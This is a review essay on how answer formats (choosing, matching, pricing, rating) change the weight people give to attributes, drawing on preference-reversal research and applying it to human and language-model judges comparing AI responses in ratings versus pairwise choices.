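The twelve segments of a noise are all measured in decibels, but price and safety have no common unit. Anyone comparing two cars therefore has to decide how much extra money the extra safety is worth. Judging a written answer is more like comparing cars than judging a noise, because accuracy and length have no common unit either. In studies of such trade-offs, changing the response format has often reversed which option people favour.

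### Choosing and matching

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people about a country where roughly 600 people die on the roads each year and the government is considering two road safety programmes.

| | Deaths per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X, which saves more lives. In another version of the task, called matching, the cost of X was missing, and people filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who writes $30 million should prefer Y if X costs $55 million. Only 4% of people gave amounts that implied a preference for X.

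In a weighted sum, let w₁ be the weight of one death and w₂ the weight of a million dollars. X causes 70 fewer deaths than Y and costs $43 million more, so a person should favour X if

70w₁ > 43w₂

This means w₁/w₂ must be above 0.61, so preventing a death must be worth more than about $614,000. A person who fills in $30 million is paying an extra $18 million to prevent 70 deaths, or about $257,000 per death prevented.

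If people gave the attributes the same weights in both tasks, the two percentages should have been about the same. Tversky and colleagues therefore proposed contingent weighting, in which the ratio between the weights depends on the task. They also proposed that the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching, a pattern called the prominence effect.

*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (2022) reported a larger test with 1,348 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts. Participants first filled in values that made pairs of medical treatments equally good, and later chose between treatments they had matched. One treatment in each pair was better for health and the other was cheaper. If people had chosen at random between equally good options, they would have picked the one that was better for health about half the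 time. The public picked it in 92% of choices, and the experts in 84%.

The direction of this result is clear, but the percentages don't measure how far the weights moved. When two options are exactly tied, even a tiny increase in the weight on health will lead people to choose the option that is better on health every time. People may also break ties by looking at the attribute they care about most, without giving it more weight in other decisions. Options that differ clearly in overall value would be a better test of the size of the effect.

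One explanation is that choice encourages a shortcut. People choosing between programmes can pick the one that saves more lives without working out how much money those lives are worth, as they must when filling in a cost. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended this idea from choice and matching to qualitative and quantitative tasks in general. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or priced them. Results for ratings fell in between.

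The judgments of preference strength in that study were graded, but they followed the same pattern as choices. Comparing two options seems to have led people to favour the important attribute even when they could say "slightly better", so the main divide was not between binary and graded answers.

It also seems odd to call a judgment of strength qualitative. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) proposed instead that the important attribute gains weight when people try to tell options apart and loses weight when they try to make options equal. This explanation fits judgments of strength more naturally. It also means that changing the instructions could shift the weights even if the answer scale stayed the same.

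### Answers in the same units

In the road-safety problem, people who filled in the missing cost answered in dollars, which may have drawn their attention to the cost. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (1990), Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed and tested the idea that an attribute gains weight when it matches the scale of the answer, which is known as scale compatibility. Other kinds of information must first be translated into that scale, and the scale may also draw attention to attributes that resemble it.

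They gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve American companies: its market value in 1986, in billions of dollars, and its profit rank in 1987. Half the students predicted the company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank in market value. Both groups were therefore predicting the same thing from the same facts.

Students who answered in dollars gave the earlier market value a relative weight of 0.64, while those who answered in ranks gave it 0.32. Chevron had a market value of $18.0 billion and a profit rank of 26, while Dow Chemical had a market value of $15.5 billion and a profit rank of 16. On average, students predicting dollars put Chevron ahead, and students predicting ranks put Dow ahead.

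These weights come from the average predictions for only twelve companies, and the two facts about each company were correlated. The relationship between ranks and dollars may also not be linear, which can distort a regression. Slovic and colleagues therefore looked at the order of each student's predictions, which doesn't depend on how widely the student spreads the numbers. In 21 pairs of companies, one had the higher market value and the other had the better profit rank. Students predicting dollars put the company with the higher market value ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students predicting ranks. Random errors would normally pull both figures towards 50%, shrinking the difference.

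The researchers found a weaker effect when 258 participants predicted how imaginary students would do in a history course. Participants saw each student's letter grade in one earlier course and class rank in another. The letter grade had a relative weight of 0.51 when participants predicted a grade and 0.40 when they predicted a rank.

Anchoring could produce these results. A person predicting a grade may start with the grade they have just read and adjust it too little for the class rank. To test this, Slovic and colleagues asked another 78 students which of two people would get the higher grade, or which would get the higher rank. These students gave no numbers, so they had nothing to adjust. They picked the person with the better earlier grade 56% of the time when the question was about grades and 49% when it was about ranks. The effect remained (p < 0.05), but the gap was 7 percentage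 points, compared with 16 in the number task, so anchoring probably accounts for a good part of the effect in numerical predictions.

In the company and course experiments, the units of the answer changed but its type stayed the same. A choice has no units, so scale compatibility shouldn't favour either attribute. When a rater gives a score or a price, the attribute that most resembles that scale should get more weight.

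### Bets that people choose but price lower

The best-known effect of response format on preference involves bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this:

- a safe bet with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

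The two bets, one safe and one a long shot, are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Students chose the safe bet in 51% of pairs but put a higher price on it in only 12%. Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal, and almost three-quarters of the students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet.

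Scale compatibility offers an explanation. A price and a prize are both in dollars, so the prize should count for more when people set prices than when they choose. Slovic and colleagues describe a model by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1989) that expresses this with a single number for each task. For a bet with a chance P of winning X dollars and no losses, people act as if they compared

log P + a log X

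The number a is the weight of the prize relative to the weight of the probability. In this model, a bet is worth as much as a certain payment of

X × P^(1/a)

Suppose a person's a is 0.7 when choosing between bets and 1 when setting prices for them. Both values are invented, but the bets resemble those in the experiments.

| | 35/36 chance of $4 | 11/36 chance of $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth when choosing (a = 0.7) | $3.84 | $2.94 |
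| Worth when pricing (a = 1) | $3.89 | $4.89 |

This person will choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The extra weight on the prize raises the price of the long shot by almost $2, but raises the price of the safe bet by only 5 cents because winning that bet is already nearly certain.

The 1989 study tested whether long shots were overpriced by also having participants choose between each bet and a fixed amount of cash. Someone who prices a long shot at $6 but would rather have $5 than play it has overpriced it by their own standards. Overpricing of long shots was the main cause of reversals. Less than 10% came from underpricing of safe bets, and less than 10% from intransitive preferences, where a person prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A. The estimated weight of the prize was higher in pricing than in choice for 87% of the 179 participants.

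If reversals occur because prizes and prices are both in dollars, they should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and colleagues replaced the money in some bets with prizes such as cinema passes and trips, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. People chose the safe bet about as often as before, but they priced it above the other bet in 54% of cases, up from 33%. It isn't surprising that some reversals remained, since people still had to translate the new prizes into dollars.

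Reversals also occurred when the options involved no risk. When 169 students chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, they took the earlier payment 74% of the time. When they stated how much immediate cash they would accept in place of each payment, they valued the earlier one more highly only 25% of the time.

Another experiment suggests that prominence also matters. Two hundred people judged pairs of bets by choice, pricing and matching. In matching, some filled in a missing probability and others a missing prize.

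| Task | Responses favouring the safe bet |
|---|---|
| Choice | 76% |
| Matching on probability | 73% |
| Matching on the prize | 49% |
| Pricing | 37% |

Under scale compatibility alone, results from choice should fall between those from the two kinds of matching, because people don't respond in dollars or probabilities when they choose. But the results were about the same as those from matching on probability. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people saw probability as more important than money, so prominence raised its weight in choice. They acknowledged reaching this conclusion after seeing the data. In their earlier work, they had seen no reason to think probability was more important.

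A weakness of both ideas is that researchers have no general way to measure in advance how well an attribute matches an answer scale, and they may also have to guess which attribute people consider more important. The match is easy to judge for dollars and ranks. It is harder to judge for the chance of winning and a score from 0 to 100, although some evidence suggests that they match. In an experiment by Schkade and Johnson (1988), which Slovic and colleagues describe, people set a pointer higher for long shots when giving prices and higher for safe bets when giving ratings out of 100. Both scales allowed graded answers, so a numerical answer can favour either attribute, depending on what the number stands for.

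### Noise, incentives and rival explanations

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether people were simply careless. Their model gave each person a true preference and allowed random errors in both choosing and pricing. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, the model gives

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

Here a is the share of pairs in which the person chose the safe bet and also priced it higher, and d is the share in which they chose the long shot and priced it higher. The other two shares are reversals: b is choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher, and c is choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher. For any probability p, p(1 − p) is at most 0.25. The estimates of p(1 − p) in their three experiments ran from about 0.27 to 0.32, so no value of p could fit.

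In the first experiment, people favoured the safe bet 51% of the time when choosing and 12% of the time when pricing. Errors pull percentages towards 50, so one true preference could produce both figures only if people were choosing almost at random. But most people never described their preference as "slight", and they felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about those they didn't.

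This rules out errors that are equally likely in both directions, but not every kind of noise. The long shot in the example could win $16, so a person unsure of its value can overprice it by much more than a bet that can win only $4. If upward errors are larger than downward ones, noise could raise the average price of long shots and create reversals mostly in one direction. It's harder to see how this would explain the company predictions, where students who answered in ranks gave more weight to the attribute presented in ranks.

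The way people set prices also matters. In the second experiment, 66 people stated the most they would pay to play each bet instead of the least they would accept for it. They priced long shots 4 cents below their average payout, whereas people in the first experiment priced them $3.56 above it, and reversals became less common. But 46 of the 66 still made the expected reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

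The results for losses fit the units explanation poorly. Losses are also in dollars, so they should have gained weight when people named prices. Across the 49 pairs in the second experiment, differences in the possible loss strongly predicted which bet people chose (a correlation of 0.82) but not the prices they named. The ratio between the prizes predicted prices (0.55) but had almost no relation to choices (−0.03). These results fit better with Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation, that people started with the amount they could win and lowered it too little to allow for everything else, in which case the starting point would matter more than the units.

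People's choices and prices conflicted even when they played for real money. In the third experiment, 14 people played the bets with a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made each decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last one. Under the selling rules, people did best by naming an honest price. In 32% of pairs, they chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, while in 5% they chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher.

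The experimenter then told 11 of these people that their answers were inconsistent. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two kept their answers even then. If you price a long shot at $7 and a safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet, a trader can sell you the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, buy that back for $4 and start again, taking $3 from you each time.

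Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, using bets with positive and negative average payouts (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1973). Slovic and colleagues cite later experiments, including one by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott in 1979, in which reversals persisted despite payments designed to encourage consistency. A lack of incentives therefore can't be the whole explanation.

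Another rival explanation is that people value bets the same way each time but express that value differently. William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn proposed a theory of this kind in 1987. A single rule for turning value into a number can't change the order of two bets if higher values always get higher numbers, so the rule would have to differ between bets, perhaps because people place each price between zero and that bet's own prize. The prize would then influence the number without affecting how much the person liked the bet. Its decision weight would still rise, because decision weight describes influence on the answer. Slovic and colleagues replied that the theory allows for reversals but doesn't predict all the compatibility effects they had found.

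Another version of compatibility has replicated poorly. In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed that good features count for more when people choose an option and bad features count for more when they reject one. An option with many good and bad features might then be both chosen and rejected more often than a plain one. *Accentuation and compatibility* reported a preregistered replication with 1,026 people. Two of the eight problems gave results like the original, two gave opposite results, and four showed no effect. The overall effect was −0.01 standard deviations. This is strong evidence against Shafir's prediction for those problems. It doesn't count directly against the results with dollars and ranks, because everyone gave a binary answer and the prediction concerned good and bad features, not units.

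### One option or two

A person naming a price usually sees one bet at a time, while a person choosing sees two together. One participant in the roulette experiment told Lichtenstein and Slovic that the long shot seemed to have a different value when he wasn't comparing it with another bet. Reversals could therefore come entirely from how many bets people see at once, rather than from the answer scale.

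Slovic and colleagues tested this with the delayed payments. A new group of 184 students chose between the same pairs and rated each payment alone from 0 to 20. Ratings, like prices, are given to one option at a time, but they are not in dollars. If seeing options separately caused the reversals, ratings should have differed from choices as often as prices did. People chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it higher 76% of the time. Only 11% of response patterns were reversals, compared with 52% when people gave prices. For these options, people's preferences were much the same whether they gave separate graded ratings or made binary choices.

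The result might not extend to other attributes, because most people can tell whether $2,500 is a lot of money, or five years a long wait, without comparing it with another offer. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) studied attributes that are harder to judge alone. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
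| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |

Students who saw both music dictionaries offered more for B, which had a torn cover but more entries than A's 10,000. Among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered about $24 and those who saw B about $20. Everyone stated a price in dollars, so the answer scale can't explain the difference. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing the dictionaries side by side makes it obvious that 10,000 entries is not very many.

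The evidence is stronger for a shift than for a full reversal. Students who saw only A and those who saw only B did not give significantly different prices (p = 0.1), but the price difference changed significantly between the two kinds of presentation (p < 0.001). Hsee got a similar result in another experiment, with two job candidates who differed in their university grades and in how many programs they had written in an unfamiliar computer language. The number of programs counted for more when students saw the candidates together.

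Hsee's best evidence comes from making a difficult attribute easier to judge. He asked 202 students to price one or both of two CD players. Player A had a total harmonic distortion, a measure of sound quality, of 0.003% and held 5 discs. Player B had a distortion of 0.01% and held 20. Students knew that lower distortion was better, but most had little idea whether 0.01% was good. They offered more for A when they saw both players, but more for B when each student saw only one. Other students were told that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for A whether they saw one player or both, so the reversal disappeared.

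Prominence doesn't easily explain this result, because the range told students how good each player's sound was but gave them no reason to care more about sound. Scale compatibility doesn't explain it either, because all the answers were prices. The result also means that people don't always need a second option to judge a difficult attribute, since a description of the usual range can be enough.

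Students in Hsee's separate conditions saw only one dictionary or CD player. Someone who rates a hundred dictionaries one by one will soon learn that 10,000 entries is low. We therefore expect the effect to shrink during a long rating session, especially if the options are similar enough to compare. In the loudness experiments, for example, listeners had heard hundreds of noises by the end.

Hsee (1998) later reported that people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more highly than a set with those 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they saw just one of the sets. When they saw both, they preferred the larger one. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) described its replication of this research as mostly successful.

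The replication had 403 participants and covered three of the original studies. According to a conference abstract by the team, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the preference for less appeared in all three when people evaluated the options separately. The differences between the options were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original studies. But the team found weaker support for the apparently obvious preference for more when people saw both options. A format effect is a difference between the two presentations, so the result from separate evaluations doesn't establish one if the joint evaluations are less clear.

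*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) independently varied how bets were presented and how people answered. People preferred the riskier bets when they evaluated them separately and the less risky ones when they evaluated them jointly, whether they answered by choosing or by naming a selling price. This seriously challenges the idea that matching units cause most reversals between bets, because presentation shifted preferences in both answer formats.

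It doesn't fit evaluability perfectly, either. If the riskier bets offered larger prizes at lower odds, like the long shots above, the prize counted for more when people saw only one bet. Hsee's account would then work only if a prize is easier to judge alone than a probability, which isn't obvious. Presentation also can't explain why reversals became rarer when Slovic and colleagues replaced the cash prizes, since people still priced those bets one at a time. Both presentation and answer scale seem to matter, and their relative importance may depend on the options.

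### Which attribute should gain weight

The three mechanisms make different predictions about where an attribute should count for more.

| Mechanism | Attribute that gains weight | Format in which it gains weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | The most important one | Choices and graded preferences between two options, compared with matching or pricing |
| Scale compatibility | The one most like the answer scale | Prices, ranks or scores that resemble the attribute, compared with plain choices or other scales |
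| Evaluability | The one that is hard to judge alone | Two options shown together, whether people choose or give numbers |

The predictions can agree or conflict. Suppose people are buying a used car and care most about safety. If they know that a car's crash-test score is 34 but not what counts as a good score, they should give safety more weight when they see two cars together. Prominence should increase that weight further if they have to choose between the cars instead of pricing them. If safety is expressed in stars out of five, most people can judge it without seeing another car. Showing two cars may then add weight to a less familiar attribute, such as engine size, and partly cancel the effect of prominence.

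Scale compatibility depends on how the question is worded. Asking what the car is worth in dollars should draw attention to recent repair bills, while asking for a rating from one to five stars should give more weight to a safety score given in stars. Fischer and Hawkins found that prominence was much stronger than scale compatibility in decisions without risk. We might therefore expect switching from pricing to choosing to matter more for the car than switching from dollars to stars, although the bets suggest that the relative strength of the two effects can differ when outcomes are uncertain.

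None of these mechanisms explains the loudness result well. All the segments of a noise are in decibels, so neither format should favour one segment because of its units. Listeners heard one noise at a time in both tasks, so evaluability is unlikely to explain the result. Prominence seems the best candidate, since "loud" or "soft" is a more qualitative answer than a number, but it predicts the wrong direction if the opening is the most important part of a sound, as the earlier verdict studies suggest. The opening should then count for more in verdicts, but Ponsot and colleagues found that it counted for more when listeners gave numbers. The studies of road safety, medical treatments and bets can't settle this, because in their binary tasks people chose between two options instead of giving a verdict on one.

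## Ratings and pairwise choices of the same AI responses

People who compare AI systems usually either rate one answer at a time or choose between two. Bansal and colleagues were among the first to check whether the two methods favour the same answers. Their 2023 study used models that are now old, but it is still useful because it collected both ratings and choices from people and from a model.

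Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between two answers. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, did the same for 500 of the pairs. Four people rated each answer, and four compared each pair. Everyone was told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment.

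The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, counting an answer rated 5 as preferred to one rated 4. These preferences disagreed with the choices on about 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Thirteen people gave ratings and a different thirteen made choices, so the two groups may simply have had different tastes. The loudness experiments avoided this problem because every listener did both tasks.

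### What the 60% consists of

The human results, as percentages of the 500 pairs, were as follows.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Ratings: response 1 higher** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **Ratings: response 2 higher** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Most of the disagreement between the two formats involves ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 42,000 comparisons, follow a similar pattern.

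| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, as a share of pairs with a winner in both formats | 34% | 38% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 38% |

The last row is the agreement we would expect if the ratings and choices were unrelated but each format kept its own share of ties and winners. Actual agreement was only 4 to 8 percentage points higher. The formats look more closely related without the ties. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time for people and 62% for the model, compared with about 50% by chance.

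The rules for ties differed between the formats. People making choices saw a button labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". People giving ratings saw one answer at a time, so they couldn't try to avoid ties, and many of them gave a 7.

Rounding may have added more ties. Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result to a whole number in their examples and their analysis of agreement. Averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5, a tie, while the closer averages of 5.33 and 5.67 become 5 and 6, which counts as a preference. For choices, they took the majority answer among three people, or picked one of the answers at random if all three differed.

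A tie in the choice task meant something different for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose prompt offered only two options. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. This happened in 47.1% of pairs, so the tie rate largely measures how often the model's preference depended on order. The researchers also told the model to think step by step before giving a rating, whereas in the choice task they told it to print only its choice.

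### Disagreement within one format

Noise alone could produce many of the opposite winners. Suppose people have the same preferences in both formats, but each format reveals the true preference only 78% of the time, with independent errors. The two formats would then produce opposite winners in 34% of pairs, which matches the observed rate, without any change in weights.

Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out this kind of noise for bets because most of the reversals went in the same direction. Here the labels "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary, so the direction of a reversal is uninformative. It would be informative if the researchers sorted the responses in each pair by an attribute, such as accuracy, and found that choices favoured the more accurate response more often than ratings did.

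There is also no second set of choices between the same answers, made by a different group of people, to show how often two sets of choices disagree. The nearest substitute is a comparison between one person's choices and the majority of three others. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement in that comparison, giving half credit when only one side was "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices is 63.1%.

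These two figures aren't quite comparable. A majority of three is less noisy than one person, so if noise were the only problem, agreement between the two formats should have been somewhat higher than 62.7%, but the different rules for ties would lower it. The figures still suggest that people using the same format disagreed with each other about as much as the two formats did.

Bansal and colleagues found that when ratings and choices favored different answers, the two answers' ratings were closer, differing by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both formats picked the same winner. The people making choices also disagreed more about these pairs. The researchers suggested that when two answers are close, people decide by focusing on one quality, such as accuracy. That may be true, but noise is also most likely to change the winner when answers are close. A single person's rating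 typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, almost as much as the 1.28-point gap between the answers.

The 60% figure was stable, changing by only 1 or 2 points when different sets of three people were used from the four available. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs. But a stable rate of disagreement doesn't show how often the same pair would get the same verdict again.

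*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides such a baseline for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model chose between the two answers in 29 pairs, 50 times per pair, and scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices went against its own majority choice for that pair. Two runs disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority. If 20% of the choices for a pair go against the majority, two random runs will disagree 32% of the time.

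About a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, but for more than a quarter, over 20% of the choices went against the majority. Yagubyan picked pairs of good answers, so the models may be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and Yagubyan concluded that choices can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. But the answers scored about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so their scores had little room to differ. A model that applies the same weights in both formats could also consistently choose an answer it scores just 0.2 points higher.

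Rewording the choice prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. This matters for any comparison of formats in models, because rating prompts and choice prompts are always worded differently. Some of the disagreement between formats may come from the wording, even if seeing two answers or giving a number has no effect.

People are also inconsistent within one format. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two datasets of human scores for cases where one person had judged two very similar prompts and answers. The typical person routinely gave such pairs scores at least 15 points apart, so the inconsistency was not limited to a few careless people. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences, since the items were not identical.

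People's choices may be less noisy than their ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings in both formats. They agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them, in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged. The advantage was largest for overall quality. Higher agreement could mean that each expert was more consistent, or that the experts weighted the qualities more similarly. We can't tell from agreement which qualities gained influence.

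### Coarse and crowded scores

A short rating scale can by itself make a judge's ratings and choices disagree. A judge who slightly prefers one answer may still give both a 4 out of 5 and then pick a winner when comparing them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argued in *TrustJudge* that this is the main reason models' scores and choices conflict.

In a comparison of scores from 1 to 5 with choices for 10,800 pairs of answers, the rate of conflict between the two formats was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, 28% for GPT-4o, and 37% for a much smaller Llama model. These rates count a tie in only one format as a conflict.

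The researchers then made the scores finer by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the language model gives each one. Normally only the score the model prints is used. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6, which show a preference for the first answer.

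Using such averages on a 100-point scale reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Coarse scoring therefore seems to cause about a third of the first model's conflicts and a fifth of the second's. The rest could come from noise, the order of the answers or changed weights. Wang and colleagues didn't vary any attribute of the answers, so their results can't separate these causes.

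Scores can also be in the right order but too high or too low overall, when a judge is generous or harsh. Changing the cut-off corrects this without changing the weights. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) examined language models that judge research papers. Comparing papers seemed to match human scores better than rating them one by one, but the advantage disappeared after an adjustment for the overall level of each method's scores, so the ratings had apparently ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons had.

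Models that score with a rubric, a written description of what each score means, also tend to favour scores at particular positions in the list, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026). If this bias raises or lowers every score equally, it too leaves the weights unchanged.

Format seems to matter less when differences in quality are large. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge different versions of a system that looks up documents before answering. The judging method changed the exact ranking of the versions but not the broad tiers. Either noise or a modest change in weights could explain this, since neither is likely to reverse a large difference.

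### Density, accuracy and length

Bansal and colleagues claim in their abstract that people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when choosing between two. This would mean that raters give more weight to density in ratings and to accuracy in choices.

The example in the main text shows the opposite pattern, with people giving ratings penalizing errors more and people making choices favoring the more elaborate answer. The task was to write a question containing a blank, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Neither answer did this properly. Two of the three people making choices preferred the longer answer, and one of them called the shorter one boring by comparison. The people giving ratings gave the longer answer an average below 2 and the shorter one an average above 4. They complained that the longer answer broke the rules about length and names.

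A second example fits the same pattern. The question was what the video game series Age of Empires is. One answer summarized the text provided, and the other mostly copied it. All three people making choices preferred the copied version because it had more detail. The people giving ratings scored it slightly lower than the summary and complained that it copied the text and stopped mid-sentence. The summary also stopped mid-sentence, so the people choosing may have seen this as a flaw both answers shared.

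These explanations came from a separate exercise with 50 instructions, in which three people explained each rating or choice. The researchers printed a handful of examples but didn't report how often people mentioned accuracy or density in each format, or estimate weights for either attribute. The examples can suggest a hypothesis, but they don't support the abstract's claim.

Length is the only attribute for which the researchers published figures in both formats. The answers people chose and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. Answers that people rated 2 averaged 45 words and those they rated 7 averaged 48, with no steady rise in between. Length therefore seems to have had little influence on people in either format. However, the researchers capped answers at 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so all of them were short, and length can't have much effect if it barely varies.

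GPT-3.5-Turbo's results are less clear. Answers it rated 2 averaged 32 words, compared with 47 for those it rated 7, but the answers it chose were slightly shorter than the ones it rejected. Length may have affected only its ratings, or very short answers may have tended to have other serious flaws. We can't tell without a regression that includes those flaws.

### Changing the style of an answer

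A better way to measure an attribute's influence is to change only that attribute, as loudness researchers do with segments of a noise. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) did this for both ratings and pairwise choices, so it provides the most direct evidence discussed here on weights in AI judging. The only judges were four open AI models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

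In one experiment, the judges first chose between pairs of existing chatbot answers and scored the same answers from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a different style, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The researchers counted how often the rewritten answer now won.

| Style of the rewritten answer | Now wins by score | Now wins by choice |
|---|---|---|
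| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More polite and agreeable | 9.7% | 34.9% |

A losing answer can win only if its new style has a larger effect than whatever made it lose. The measure is therefore closer to a relative weight than the raw change in score would be. The results suggest that style has much more influence relative to everything else in the answer when the judge sees two answers.

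The three styles are very different, yet on average they changed almost the same share of choices. The cause may be something common to all three rewrites, such as the more polished prose of the model that wrote them. The researchers had no neutral rewrite for comparison, in which the same model rephrased the answer without making it more assertive, wordier or more polite. They also rewrote only losing answers, so some choices may have changed simply because the two answers were close and any rewording could have reversed the result.

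Another experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a computer could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges were told to consider only these rules. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called them equal in only 2% to 7% when choosing between them.

This result supports only limited conclusions. An answer that follows every rule already deserves a 7, the top of the scale, so the ratings could hide a preference for assertiveness. In the choice task, a judge that avoids ties has to pick a winner on style, the only difference between the responses. Even a tiny weight on style could then decide every case, as with the exactly matched medical treatments.

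The most useful test set style against the rules. Here the researchers made answers that broke one, two or all three rules, and then made those answers more assertive. A judge with a simple weighted sum will prefer an assertive answer that breaks k rules to a plain answer that breaks none if

weight of assertiveness > k × weight of one rule

If a judge prefers the assertive answer when it breaks one rule but not when it breaks two, assertiveness is worth between one and two rule violations to that judge. We can compare this ratio across response formats.

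Without the change in style, the judges usually identified the answer that followed the rules in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several. Making the worse answer assertive hardly affected the accuracy of scores but sharply reduced the accuracy of choices, mainly when that answer broke one or two rules. For the two large models tested, assertiveness therefore seems to have had more weight relative to following a rule when the judge chose between answers than when it scored them. Tripathi and colleagues reported how often the judges were right and didn't estimate the weights, but a researcher could calculate them from this kind of data.

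The prominence effect doesn't explain this pattern well. The judges had been told that only the rules mattered, so the rules should have carried more weight in choices than in ratings. Evaluability explains it somewhat better if judges notice an assertive tone mainly when they see it next to a plainer one, though nobody tested this.

Two other studies used suitable methods but didn't compare formats. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) added source titles, citation markers and similar displays to one of two answers and measured how this affected models' choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) used regression to estimate which features influenced four model judges, and found that three of the four favoured longer answers. Applying either method to both scores and choices of the same answers would directly test whether the format changes the weights.

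### Noticing a flaw and giving it weight

A judge may notice a flaw and still give it little weight. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two answers. All seven agreed that the first was more cautious and qualified and that the second was more direct, but two preferred the first overall and five preferred the second.

Something similar may happen when models compare answers. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked good but did not follow it. It also used MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot answers with human verdicts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model agreed with people.

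| Judge | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, choices | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
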